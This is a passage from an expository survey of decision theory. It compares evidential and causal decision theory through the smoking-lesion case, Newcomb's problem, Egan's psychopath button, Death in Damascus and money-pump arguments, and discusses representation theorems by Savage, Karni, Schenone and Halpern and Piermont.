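The condition applies only if the graph is *value sufficient*, meaning that it includes every shared effect of any two variables in it. For example, someone might think the value of drinking orange juice has nothing to do with her medication until she learns that the two together make her ill. Her graph was missing the illness. To add it, she only has to give the illness a value and revise the values of its direct causes.

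For a cost of acting, the condition has several consequences:

- The cost may depend on the act's direct effects. Passing is an effect of studying, so the student's lost fun can cost 4 if she passes and 6 if she fails.
- It may depend on the act's causes, including the agent's motives. An agent can think a lie is worse if she tells it out of malice.
- It may not depend on later effects once the direct ones are fixed. Suppose a lie gives a friend a false belief, which may then lead her to lose money. The loss is bad in its own right, but it shouldn't also make the lie itself worse.

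The third consequence is more controversial than it appears in Vassend's medical example. Many people blame a liar more when someone acts on the lie and suffers for it. They could say that the harm changes their judgment of the liar but not the value of the lie, but not everyone would accept that distinction.

The condition also helps with the agent who finds exertion harder when she is ill. If illness makes people less likely to exert themselves, it is a cause of the act, and the cost may depend on it. If a third factor instead influences both illness and exertion, the cost may depend on illness only if illness and exertion have a shared effect, such as exhaustion. The graph should then include exhaustion, and most of what looked like an intrinsic cost will belong to the outcome.

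In the lesion graph, smoking has no effects and cancer doesn't cause it. The value function should therefore be additive, meaning that smoking adds the same value with or without cancer, as the +10 does.

But the condition can fail if u is Jeffrey's desirability, which Vassend's framework allows. An evidential agent's desirabilities break it in this example. Before she decides, her situation is worth −25 if she is equally likely to smoke or abstain. News that she will smoke lowers this to −32, because it is evidence that she will get cancer. If she already knows that she will get cancer, her situation is worth −93, and news that she smokes raises it to −90. Smoking therefore adds −7 in the first case and 3 in the second, though the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 in both.

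One assumption in Vassend's main argument for the condition comes from CDT, namely that we should judge an intervention only by its effects, and that other facts matter only if they influence those effects. He says the condition itself doesn't commit anyone to CDT, and this seems right for the values in V(o,a). But Jeffrey's desirabilities already include the evidence that the act provides, so an evidential agent has no reason to expect them to meet the condition.

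Nozick's symbolic values are harder to reconcile with Vassend's condition. A football fan, alone at home, might want to have been wearing her team's scarf if they win but not care if they lose. Wearing the scarf doesn't affect the match, and the result doesn't affect whether she wears it. Vassend could add a shared effect to the graph, such as a happy memory of wearing the scarf for a win. Her values would then fit the condition if she cares only about the memory, but not if she cares about having worn the scarf whether or not she remembers it. Vassend claims only that rational decisions should *often* meet the condition, so the fan may be an exception, but he doesn't say how to tell when the condition applies.

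## Should dependence on the action sit in the probabilities or in the values?

In 1992 the computer scientist David Poole proposed a formula in which an action makes a difference only through the value function. If e is the agent's evidence and ω is a possible world, the utility of an action A is:

**μ(A|e) = Σ_ω μ(ω,A) × P(ω|e)**

The probabilities here depend on the evidence but not on A. Pearl objected that the agent must then assign a separate value to every pair of world and action. He preferred to let the action change the agent's beliefs about what will happen, and to give each consequence the same value whichever action leads to it.

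### Pearl's objection

Suppose the evidence is that a light is on, and the action is to turn it off. P(ω|e) gives all its weight to worlds where the light is on, so Poole's formula evaluates turning it off using only worlds where it is still on. Pearl calls the results absurd, unless ω is time-indexed to distinguish the light's state before the action from its state afterward.

With dates, Poole's formula can be sensible. If each ω describes only things the action doesn't influence, the formula has the same form as Lewis's, which averages over dependency hypotheses. Problems arise when ω includes things the action can change.

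In another of Pearl's examples, one robot complains that it is too dark, and a second tells it to push the light switch up. The first replies that the switch is already up, so the second tells it to push the switch down. Suppose that 90% of switches are normal, so that up means on, and the rest are reversed. Light is worth 1 and darkness 0, and before anyone looked, the switch was equally likely to be up or down. Given only that the room is dark, pushing the switch up has a 0.9 chance of producing light. If the switch is also known to be up, it must be reversed, and that chance falls to zero.

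If ω specified only that the room is dark, μ(dark, push up) would have to fall from 0.9 to 0 when the robots learned where the switch was, even though their view of how good light is hadn't changed. It would fall because it included a belief about the wiring.

Pearl allows actions to have costs. He notes that decision theorists customarily assign direct costs to actions, which makes utility depend on the action. When nobody has listed the actions in advance, he finds it more convenient to attach the cost to a precondition that must hold before the action can have any effect.

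### How values can imitate probabilities

An observer who sees only what an agent chooses may be unable to tell whether the action has entered through her probabilities or her values. Suppose an agent conditions on her acts, as EDT recommends, but replaces the value u(o) of each outcome with:

**V′(o,a) = u(o) × P(o|do(a)) / P(o|a)**

When she multiplies V′(o,a) by P(o|a), the conditional probabilities cancel:

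**Σ_o P(o|a) × V′(o,a) = Σ_o P(o|do(a)) × u(o)**

The right-hand side is the causal expected utility. If both agents also subtract the same cost c(a), they make the same choices. The calculation requires P(o|a) to be positive for every outcome that could follow from do(a).

In the lesion example, the probability of cancer is 0.30 under both do(smoke) and do(abstain), but 0.42 conditional on smoking and 0.18 conditional on abstaining. The original value of cancer is −100, so its new value is −100 × 0.30/0.42 = −71.4 after smoking and −100 × 0.30/0.18 = −166.7 after abstaining. Not getting cancer is still worth 0.

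| | Conditional probability of cancer | New value of cancer | Pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.42 | −71.4 | 10 | −20 |
| Abstain | 0.18 | −166.7 | 0 | −30 |

These are the totals that CDT gave, so this evidential agent smokes.

A causal agent can imitate an evidential one in the same way. If she gives cancer a probability of 0.30 whether or not she smokes, but values it at −140 after smoking and −60 after abstaining, her totals are −32 for smoking and −18 for abstaining, so she abstains.

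An even simpler imitation adds a fixed amount to each act's total. Adding 12 for smoking and subtracting 12 for abstaining changes the evidential totals from −32 and −18 to −20 and −30. An observer could interpret these adjustments as a liking for smoking and a dislike of abstaining.

### Changing the stakes

Now suppose an insurer promises the agent a payment if she gets cancer, large enough to make cancer worth −50 instead of −100.

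| Value of cancer | EDT: smoke, abstain | CDT: smoke, abstain | Amounts needed to imitate CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −32, −18 | −20, −30 | +12, −12 |
| −50 | −11, −9 | −5, −15 | +6, −6 |

When insurance halves the stakes, the amounts must halve to +6 and −6, because they stand in for a difference in probability multiplied by the stakes. Someone who really liked smoking would have no reason to like it half as much after buying insurance.

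The imitation fails if cancer becomes twice as bad, at −200, while the adjustments stay at +12 and −12. The evidential agent would then value smoking at −62 and abstaining at −48, so she would abstain. A causal agent would value them at −50 and −60 and still smoke.

An observer can learn more by asking how much each agent would have to be paid to abstain. Let cancer be worth −L, with payments measured in the same units as utility. The causal agent asks for 10, whatever L is. The evidential agent with the fixed amounts asks for 34 − 0.24L, which is 10 when L is 100 but 22 when L is 50. The 34 is how much more she likes smoking than abstaining, apart from their results. The 0.24 is how much higher her probability of cancer is if she smokes than if she abstains. The observer can find both numbers from her answers at two values of L, provided that the 34 doesn't vary with L and the insurance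 doesn't change her probabilities.

### Changing the information

Changing the stakes doesn't distinguish the agent who rescales her values from a causal agent. If cancer becomes half as bad, both of her values halve, to −35.7 and −83.3, because the ratio between the two kinds of probability hasn't changed. Her totals therefore still match the causal ones.

An evidential agent whose values have been adjusted to imitate a causal agent can stop matching it when she gets new information. If a scan shows that she has the lesion, her probability of cancer is 0.5 whether she smokes or abstains, and whether she conditions or intervenes. If she still values cancer at −71.4 when she smokes and −166.7 when she abstains, smoking is worth −25.7 and abstaining −83.3, so someone would have to pay her 57.6 to abstain. A causal agent would still ask for 10. To keep imitating the causal agent, she would have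 to return both values to −100 as soon as she saw the scan, even though she had learned nothing about how bad cancer is.

She might really think cancer worse after abstaining, perhaps because she would resent having given up a pleasure for nothing. That attitude should not change after the scan. So there is a good reason to put an effect of the action into V if it stays the same when the agent learns more about the world, and into P if it changes with her beliefs. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, includes a similar principle in his account of a Bayesian agent, namely that new information changes her beliefs but not her tastes.

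### What Savage's theorem leaves open

The same kind of rescaling weakens Savage's representation theorem, a result about measuring beliefs. Like Joyce's later theorem, it derives probabilities and utilities from preferences that satisfy certain axioms. The probabilities are supposed to be unique, but Baccelli (2021) explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* that this holds only if we assume that a given consequence has the same utility in every state.

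The walker with the umbrella shows why. Her credence in rain was 0.6, which made taking the umbrella worth 5 and leaving it worth 4. Suppose we say instead that her credence is 0.5, but that everything matters 1.2 times as much to her in the rain and 0.8 times as much when it is dry:

- taking the umbrella: 0.5 × (1.2 × 5) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 5) = 5
- leaving it: 0.5 × (1.2 × 0) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 10) = 4

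No choice between acts of this kind could show which description is right. Baccelli points out that we could even attribute the same probabilities to everyone who obeys Savage's axioms, however differently they behave. We also can't tell whether someone gives a state zero probability or doesn't care what happens to her in it.

The agent's desires are easier to identify than her beliefs. The rescaling preserves the order of the consequences, and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, within any state that has positive probability under Savage's original probabilities. But it does not determine how much one state matters compared with another.

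Baccelli then lets both the probabilities and the utilities depend on the act. This suits the case of a manager whose effort affects a company's profits, because working harder makes high profits more likely but is also a burden to the manager. Economists use the term *moral hazard* for situations like this, where the agent can influence an event on which her reward depends. If only the probabilities vary with the act, her preferences violate Savage's axioms. But if the utilities vary too, the two kinds of dependence can cancel out, and her choices can look exactly like those of someone whose probabilities and utilities are both fixed.

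The rescaled lesion example shows how such a cancellation can happen. An agent can therefore obey Savage's axioms even if she thinks her acts make a difference to the probabilities.

Probabilities can vary with the act without reflecting influence or evidence. Baccelli mentions the theory of maxmin expected utility, in which a cautious agent has a set of probability functions and judges each act by the function that gives it the lowest expected utility. The agent's P_a(o) can change from act to act because different functions can be worst for different acts.

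### Influence and timing

Jacques Drèze, an economist who began working on moral hazard in 1961, describes the general difficulty in *Subjective Expected Utility with State-Dependent but Action/Observation-Independent Preferences* (2018). If the value of consequences depends on the state, decisions in standard models depend only on the products of probabilities and utility scales. Separating the probabilities from the utility scales requires some other kind of choice.

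In his early work, Drèze used choices about timing. Suppose a runner will get a prize worth 100 if a coin lands heads and she wins her race, or if it lands tails and she loses. She has a 60% chance of winning if she tries hard and a 20% chance if she coasts. If the toss comes after the race, her chance of the prize is 50% however she runs. If the toss comes first, she can try hard after heads and coast after tails, for an average chance of (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 70%. Leaving aside the effort of trying, she would give up as much as 20 units to have the toss first. A runner who thought nothing she did could affect the result of the race would be indifferent to the order.

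Ordinary expected utility theory treats the two timings as equivalent. Drèze dropped that assumption and represented the agent as choosing the best probabilities from a set. Karni notes that Drèze's theory doesn't specify how the agent brings the chosen probabilities about. To separate an action's disutility from its influence on the probabilities, we need to know which action she takes.

### Bets that isolate the cost of an action

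Karni has developed several theories in which the actions are explicit. *Subjective expected utility theory with costly actions* (2005) concerns agents who lose something by acting. *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (2005) does without Savage's states and derives a unique set of probabilities for each action.

The 2008 theory adds information that arrives before the agent acts. She chooses an action a together with a bet b, which pays an amount of money that depends on which *effect* θ occurs. For instance, the action might be exercise, the effect a heart attack, and the bet a health insurance policy. After an observation x, such as the result of a cholesterol test, the value of her choice is:

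**U(a,b|x) = Σ_θ π(θ|x,a) × u(b(θ),θ) + v(a)**

Here π(θ|x,a) is the probability of the effect given the observation and the action, u(b(θ),θ) is the value of the effect together with the payment, and v(a), written −c(a) earlier, is the value of the action itself. Karni proves that preferences satisfying seven axioms have this form, so the additive term v(a) follows from the axioms and is not just a convenient way of writing utilities. But the axioms include conditions that stop v(a) from depending on the observation or the bet.

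The theorem separates v from π with *constant utility bets*, whose payments exactly make up for the difference between good and bad effects. Suppose a heart attack is worth −100, its probability is 0.2 if the agent rests and 0.1 if she exercises, and exercise costs her 5:

| | Rest | Exercise | Advantage of exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | −20 | −15 | 5 |
| Insurance makes up the full 100 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

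With full insurance, she doesn't mind whether she has a heart attack, so her preference between the actions shows only how much she likes or dislikes the actions themselves. Removing the insurance raises the advantage of exercise by 10 units. Since a heart attack is 100 units worse than none, she must think that exercise lowers its probability by 0.1.

We couldn't use this method if we had to know her utilities before choosing the payment, so Karni identifies constant utility bets from her choices. A bad cholesterol result would normally change how strongly she prefers exercise to rest. If she holds a constant utility bet, the result makes no difference, because it only changes how likely each effect is, and the bet makes her equally well off whichever effect occurs. The theorem applies only if such bets exist, and none would if no sum of money could make up for a heart attack.

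The probabilities are unique only if the agent also thinks that her actions can change the probabilities of the effects. In the lesion case, a causal agent thinks that her choice doesn't change the probability of cancer, so we would need to offer her a further action that she expects to change it, such as preventive surgery.

The theory isn't entirely neutral between EDT and CDT. It requires the probability of each observation to be the same whatever action the agent plans. Karni justifies this by saying that the observation comes before the action. A causal agent would accept this reasoning. But an evidential agent who plans to smoke regardless of what a test for the lesion shows could treat that plan as evidence that the test will be positive, even though the test comes first.

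In *Bayesian Decision Theory And The Representation Of Beliefs*, Karni (2007) argues that Savage's theory can't deliver equivalent results, and that attributing the wrong probabilities to someone can do harm. The later paper gives the example of an insurer that must revise a policy when new information arrives. If the insurer has the customer's probabilities wrong, it may offer a policy that she would buy but that gives her no incentive to take the intended precautions.

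A fixed v(a) is also too simple when an action costs money. Suppose the value of wealth is its square root and a gym charges $36. The fee lowers the value from 20 to about 19.1 for someone who has $400 before paying, but from 10 to 8 for someone who has $100. The loss in value therefore depends on the person's wealth, which may depend on how a bet turns out. Karni (2013), in *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes*, extends the theory to such interactions between actions and wealth by letting actions affect the agent's attitude to risk.

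### Reading a causal graph from bets

Karni's method recovers how likely the agent thinks each effect is under each action, but not the causal graph behind those probabilities. Schenone (2020), in *Causality*, tries to recover the graph by having an agent first choose which variables to set by intervention and then bet money on the others.

In his example, an economist called Alex is interested in how Mr Kane's ability and education affect his earnings. One bet pays $1 if Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year and loses $1 otherwise, and another bet does the reverse. Alex might prefer the first bet after observing that Mr Kane chose to get a degree, but the second after forcing him to get one, because only a chosen degree is evidence of ability.

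Schenone says that Alex thinks education causes earnings if changing education by intervention changes how Alex bets on earnings while interventions hold every other variable fixed. Holding the others fixed limits the definition to direct causes. In the lesion example, with the lesion's presence or absence held fixed, an agent would bet on cancer at the same odds under do(smoke) and do(abstain), so there would be no arrow from smoking to cancer.

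Three axioms then connect these causal judgments to the agent's probabilities:

- There are no causal loops.
- The causes of a variable always carry information about it that nothing else supplies.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once we know the causes of both.

Given some background assumptions, Schenone proves that these axioms hold exactly when a causal graph represents the agent's beliefs, and that the graph is unique. With a fourth axiom, the probabilities after an intervention match those from the do-operator. This axiom says that once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's causes, she bets on that variable the same way whether someone set those values or observed them.

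One background assumption is that interventions don't change the utility of money, though Schenone says that he doesn't strictly need it. A fixed cost of intervening doesn't affect how Alex compares two bets after the same intervention, because the cost is the same for both and cancels.

A more important assumption is that, after any given intervention, a dollar is worth the same to the agent whatever the values of the remaining variables. This is reasonable when an economist bets on a stranger's income, but less so when someone bets on her own health. Suppose she thinks cancer has a probability of 0.3 whether she smokes or not, and that money would be worth half as much to her if she had cancer and smoked. The fair price of a small bet that pays $1 if she gets cancer is then:

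- after do(abstain): $0.30
- after do(smoke): (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = about $0.18

An observer who treated these prices as probabilities would conclude that she thinks smoking prevents cancer. Savage's theorem has the same weakness, because the bets reveal only the product of probability and utility, and separating the two requires an assumption that the bets can't confirm.

### Reading causes from indifference

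In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) model an agent who ranks interventions directly, without monetary bets. These include conditional interventions such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow a million dollars". Her utility depends on the final values of all the variables. This approach suits a government or company that cares about the results of its own policies.

Suppose an agent in a dark room can either set a switch to "up" or set both the switch to "up" and the light to "on". If she is indifferent between these, Halpern and Piermont infer that she thinks the switch will turn the light on, since setting the light as well would add nothing. They prove that preferences satisfying five axioms correspond to a set of structural equations, a probability function over the factors outside the model, and a utility function. One of the axioms requires the agent to be certain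 of the equations, so she can be uncertain only about the outside factors.

But she might also be indifferent because she doesn't care whether the light is on, in which case we can't infer from her choices what she thinks the switch does. Halpern and Piermont therefore need a stronger axiom to make the causal model unique. Under this axiom, in every situation the agent considers possible, only one value of each remaining variable passes the indifference test after an intervention.

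Their utility function allows an act to be good or bad in itself. If smoking is one of the variables, "smokes and gets cancer" can be worth −90 and "abstains and gets cancer" −100. But the function doesn't allow *intervening* to have a disutility beyond the values of the resulting variables. Suppose the light being on is worth 1 and setting it by hand takes effort worth −1. An agent who thinks the switch is broken would be indifferent between setting only the switch and setting both the switch and the light, and we would wrongly infer that she thinks the switch works. Pearl's suggestion of attaching disutilities to preconditions would help here. The model could include walking over to the lamp as a variable with its own disutility, and treat that as what the agent sets.

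Even with a complete and correct causal model, we couldn't tell whether the agent follows EDT or CDT. Suppose we ask an evidential agent in the lesion case whether she would rather have someone else make her smoke or make her abstain. Neither would be evidence about the lesion, so she would value being made to smoke at −20 and being made to abstain at −30, and prefer the first, as a causal agent would. If she then had to decide for herself, she would condition on her own choice and abstain, unless she regarded that choice as an intervention too.

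## Which probabilities should a rational agent use?

Philosophers disagree about which probabilities a rational agent should use, and knowing which ones an agent does use wouldn't settle the question. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and about 31% favoured taking one. Most of the others were undecided or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. The survey question was about the choice rather than the theory behind it, and some philosophers who take both boxes reject CDT's general rule.

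### Dominance and the richer one-boxers

The usual argument for taking both boxes is that their contents are already fixed, so taking both pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty. This argument relies on a principle of *causal dominance*: an agent should not choose an act if another is better in every possible state and she knows that she can't influence which state obtains. The condition about influence is essential. The student was wrong to use dominance reasoning because studying could change whether she passed.

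One-boxers reply that if two-boxing were rational, two-boxers would end up richer than one-boxers, but they end up poorer. With the 90% accurate predictor, people who take one box average $900,000, while people who take both average $101,000.

Lewis answered that the predictor reserves the million for people it expects to choose irrationally. When a typical two-boxer chooses, the opaque box is already empty, so she would have left with nothing if she had taken only that box. Schwarz likewise accepts that almost all one-boxers get a million and most two-boxers get $1,000, but still considers one-boxing irrational. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, attribute the difference to unequal luck, since one-boxers usually choose in a room containing over a million dollars and two-boxers usually choose in one containing $1,000.

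Both sides have their figures right, but they compare different groups. One-boxers compare everyone who takes one box with everyone who takes both, which is how EDT calculates its averages. Two-boxers compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, which CDT holds fixed. So the "richer" argument is a reason to prefer EDT only if we already think the first comparison is the right one.

### Two boxes without causal dominance

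Spencer and Wells take both boxes but think the causal dominance principle is false. In their counterexample, an agent presses either a white button or a black one, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to choose and left the other empty. Using her right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is correct 90% of the time about right-handed presses and only 50% of the time about left-handed ones.

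| | $100 in the white box | $100 in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White, right hand | 105 | 5 |
| White, left hand | 100 | 0 |
| Black, right hand | 5 | 105 |
| Black, left hand | 0 | 100 |

For each button, pressing it with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left, wherever the money is. But people who use their right hand average $15 (0.1 × $100 + $5), while people who use their left average $50. Lewis's reply doesn't work here, because $105 is available to everyone. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand, although this violates causal dominance.

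Spencer and Wells defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by distinguishing the act that is in fact best from the act that is rational given what the agent knows. Suppose an agent can take only one of three boxes. One holds $9, another holds $10, and the third is empty. The best act is to take the $10, but if she knows only which box holds the $9, the rational act is to take that one. Spencer and Wells argue that rationality requires the best act only if the agent can identify it and could still identify it on the supposition that she chooses it.

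Two-boxing passes this test because the agent knows that taking both boxes pays more, even when she supposes that she will take both. No option in the button problem passes. If she supposes she will press white, for example, she should expect the money to be in the black box, or at best be unsure where it is.

This argument doesn't use expected utility or causal dominance, but it assumes that the best act is the one that would pay the most given what is actually in the boxes. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends one-boxing, suggested an alternative to Spencer and Wells. On his proposal, the best act is the one that would have the highest expected value if the agent knew every fact that her choice gives no evidence about. The contents of the opaque box are not among those facts, so one-boxing can still be best.

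Spencer and Wells reply with another example. An envelope holds $40, and a predictor has divided $100 between boxes A and B. If it predicted that the agent would take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Suppose all $100 is in A. Spencer and Wells think taking A is obviously best, but Ahmed's proposal implies that taking the envelope is best. A one-boxer who denies that the hidden contents determine which act is best could accept this result, so the argument is more likely to reassure two-boxers than to convert one-boxers.

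### The psychopath button

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published several apparent counterexamples to CDT. In the best known, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, and he is fairly sure he isn't one. But he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose living without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, dying is worth −100, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but 0.9 conditional on pressing. The value of pressing is then:

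- CDT: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5
- EDT: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89

Under CDT, Paul presses unless he also dislikes the act itself by more than 4.5. Egan thinks pressing is irrational. *Egan and Agents* reports informal polls in which philosophers with no training in decision theory strongly agreed with him.

Smoking in the lesion example is better by 10 whether or not the agent has the lesion. Pressing is better only if Paul isn't a psychopath; if he is, it will kill him. His act is therefore evidence about what the act would cause. *Egan and Agents* proposes a modified EDT to handle both cases. The agent normally conditions on her act, but if she can tell in advance that doing so would mislead her, she replaces her conditional credences with ones that are equal across acts. In the lesion example, she would use the same probability of having the lesion for both acts, and smoke.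 Paul would keep his 0.9 and not press.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington also tries to get both answers. She weights each consequence by the probability that the act will help bring it about, supposing that the agent acts. Pressing would probably bring about Paul's death, so he doesn't press. Smoking never brings about an early death in the lesion case, so the agent smokes.

In *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, Mohajeri (2024) argues that Edgington's formula doesn't give the second answer. Suppose the probability of an early death is 0.6 given smoking and 0.2 given quitting, a long life is worth 10, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1. Smoking helps to bring about the consequence "a short life with the pleasure of smoking" because it provides the pleasure, so this consequence gets its full weight of 0.6. Smoking is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 =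 5 and quitting 0.8 × 10 = 8, as under EDT. Edgington got a different result by asking only whether smoking causes the short life, but Mohajeri finds no simple general rule for choosing which part of a consequence to ask about.

### Deliberating about the button

Defenders of CDT can object that Paul shouldn't act on the figure of 4.5, because his credences will change as he deliberates. Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01 conditional on not pressing. Since his overall credence is 0.05, he must think he is about 4.5% likely to press. When he notices that pressing has the higher expected value, he becomes more inclined to press, which is evidence that he is a psychopath. Once his credence that he is one passes 1/11, or about 9%, pressing has a negative expected value and he becomes less inclined to do it.

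His deliberation reaches an equilibrium when both acts are worth 0, at which point he thinks he is about 9% likely to press. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have defended CDT by appealing to such deliberation. On Joyce's view, Paul should use all the freely available evidence, including evidence from his own inclinations, before he acts on an expected utility. In equilibrium, he may either press or not press.

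This removes the advice to press but still permits pressing. Critics can object that Paul should expect to die if he presses, whatever he thought a moment earlier. In a review of a book by Ahmed, Schwarz says the button case involves an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence.

Other defences concern what CDT evaluates. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan judges CDT using a description of the situation inconsistent with the one CDT uses. But it concedes that CDT can recommend an unratifiable act, one that looks worse once the agent has decided on it. It regards this as a problem because deciding means forming an intention. Bales (2020) argues that Egan's objection fails if an agent's options are intentions rather than outward acts, given a popular view of what intentions are. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*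 concludes that CDT needs no modification.

Ahmed rejects CDT, but he doubts that the button case adds much to the debate. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. People who take both boxes because doing so is certain to pay more will find this hard to accept, since Paul has no such certainty about pressing the button.

### Death in Damascus

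Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus example shows a more severe instability. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted which city he will be in and plans to wait there. Suppose surviving is worth 100, dying is worth 0, and Death's predictions are right 90% of the time.

If q is the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo, then under CDT:

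- staying in Damascus: 100q
- going to Aleppo: 100(1 − q)

If he is sure he will go to Aleppo, q is 0.9, so staying looks much better, with a value of 90 compared with 10 for going. If he is sure he will stay, q is 0.1 and the values are reversed. Whichever city he decides on, he then has a reason to choose the other. Under EDT, both cities are worth 10, so he can pick either.

Deliberation can again lead to an equilibrium. If he thinks he is equally likely to stay or go, q is 0.5 and both cities are worth 50. A causal theorist can then say that either choice is permissible, which seems reasonable because nothing favours one city over the other. But the figure of 50 is misleading, because Death will find him 90% of the time whichever city he picks.

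Ahmed turned this into an objection by letting the man pay a small fee to have a coin choose his city. Death can't predict the toss. If the fee is worth 1, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49. The causal values of the two cities always add up to 100, so at least one is worth 50 or more. A causal agent therefore never buys the toss, even in equilibrium, although it would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 50%.

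Spencer and Wells say that a rational agent takes the $40 in the problem of the envelope and the two boxes, which has the same structure. They restrict CDT's rule to cases where some act maximises causal expected utility and would still do so on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Neither city meets this condition, so their rule doesn't require the man to buy the coin or to refuse it. They leave that choice to a further theory about unstable problems.

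### Bets on the past and the laws of nature

The man in Death in Damascus could escape, but Ahmed has also devised bets that a causal agent takes even though she is certain to lose. These bets involve determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

Suppose an agent is certain of determinism and must decide whether to raise her arm. Her payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the world, together with the laws, already guarantees that she won't. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives these payoffs in dollars:

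| | Past and laws guarantee that she won't raise it | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise it | 10 | −1 |
| Don't raise it | 1 | −10 |

She can't influence the past or the laws, so under CDT raising her arm is worth $(11p − 1) and not raising it is worth $(11p − 10), where p is her credence in the first column. She therefore raises it, which is $9 better in either column. But she knows that she can't win the $10, since she can't raise her arm if the past and the laws guarantee that she won't. She will lose $1 if she raises it and gain $1 if she doesn't. Ahmed and Kment both think she should leave her arm down, as EDT recommends.

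This result depends on holding the past fixed when she considers what would have happened if she had acted differently. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the past would have been almost the same, and a small "miracle" would have broken the actual laws. Some philosophers instead hold the laws fixed and let the past differ. Their approach gives the right answer to this bet, but it gives the wrong answer to a similar bet about the laws that Kment constructs.

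Kment's own proposal is to hold fixed everything that the agent's decision doesn't causally affect, including both the past and the laws. She then evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all these facts. Let D be the hypothesis that the facts she can't affect already settle whether she does a, and let ◇a mean that they are compatible with a. In words, the value of a is:

**P(D|◇a) × (EDT's value for a, given D) + P(not D|◇a) × (CDT's value for a, given not D)**

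If the facts settle what the agent does, an act a is compatible with them only if she does a. Assuming that a is possible is then the same as conditioning on a, as EDT does. If the facts don't settle what she does, every act is possible, so assuming that a is possible gives her no information about the forecast or anything else.

If an undecided agent facing the 90% accurate predictor is certain of D, one-boxing is worth 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. If she is certain that D is false, the values are 500,000 and 501,000. Suppose she is unsure about D but thinks the predictor is equally accurate either way. She then takes one box if the weight on EDT is above 0.00125, which requires a credence in D of only about 0.0025. Kment's theory therefore supports two-boxing only for people who are almost certain that nothing beyond their influence settles their choice in advance.

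One objection is that the values jump. If she thinks the past gave her choice a 99.99% chance, she takes both boxes, but if she thinks it made the choice certain, she takes one. Kment replies that what matters is her credence in the million on the assumption that each act is possible, and that this credence jumps too. This explains how the theory produces the jump, but it may not satisfy someone who finds it implausible that the last 0.01% could matter so much.

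The proposal also differs from EDT in some cases. Suppose the agent must either assert or deny that a principle L is a law, and cares only about telling the truth. Her credences are:

- 0.6 that L holds and that the past and the laws guarantee that she will deny it
- 0.1 that L holds and that they guarantee that she will assert it
- 0.3 that L is false and that nothing settles her choice

To evaluate asserting L, she ignores the 0.6, because she could not assert L in that case. The assertion then has a 0.1/0.4, or 25%, chance of being true. To evaluate denying L, she ignores the 0.1, so the denial has a 0.3/0.9, or 33%, chance of being true. She therefore denies L, although she is 70% confident that L is true. In Kment's version, her choice is no evidence about L, so under EDT she asserts it. Kment finds his answer plausible on reflection, because it follows from holding the unaffected facts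 fixed. Others may see it as a reason to doubt that principle.

Joyce defends CDT by arguing that if the past and the laws of nature determine an agent's act, she isn't really facing a choice, so she should evaluate her options assuming that her act is not determined in this way. Kment tests this argument with a bet on determinism. If determinism is true, betting on it wins $1,000,000 and betting against it loses $1,000,000. If it is false, betting on it pays nothing and betting against it pays $1. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone who is almost certain of determinism should consider only the case where it is false, and so should bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1, which Kment thinks is clearly wrong.

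### Selling boxes to a causal agent

The bets on determinism require unusual beliefs about physics. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler way to make a causal agent lose money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. Suppose her predictions are right 75% of the time.

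1. The seller never predicts that the buyer will take both boxes, so at least one box contains $3.
2. The buyer's credences that the first box is full and that the second is full therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 0.5.
3. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50, so she buys it.
4. But the seller correctly predicts a purchase 75% of the time, so the box someone buys is full only 25% of the time. On average, the buyer gains 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.

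An evidential agent conditions on buying, sees that she would lose 25 cents on average, and keeps her money.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then extend this to a sequence of choices that guarantees a loss, known as a *diachronic Dutch book*. Before the boxes go on sale, the agent can pay to avoid the offer. Schwarz gives the price as 20 cents in *More troublesome sequential choices*. A causal agent expects that she would buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so she pays. She is then certain to lose 20 cents, though she could have lost nothing by refusing both to pay and to buy.

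Deliberation helps less here than in the psychopath case, where Paul could reach a point at which pressing was no better than not pressing. Whatever the buyer thinks she will do, buying one of the boxes is worth at least 50 cents under CDT, so she can't reach an equilibrium where she is willing to refuse.

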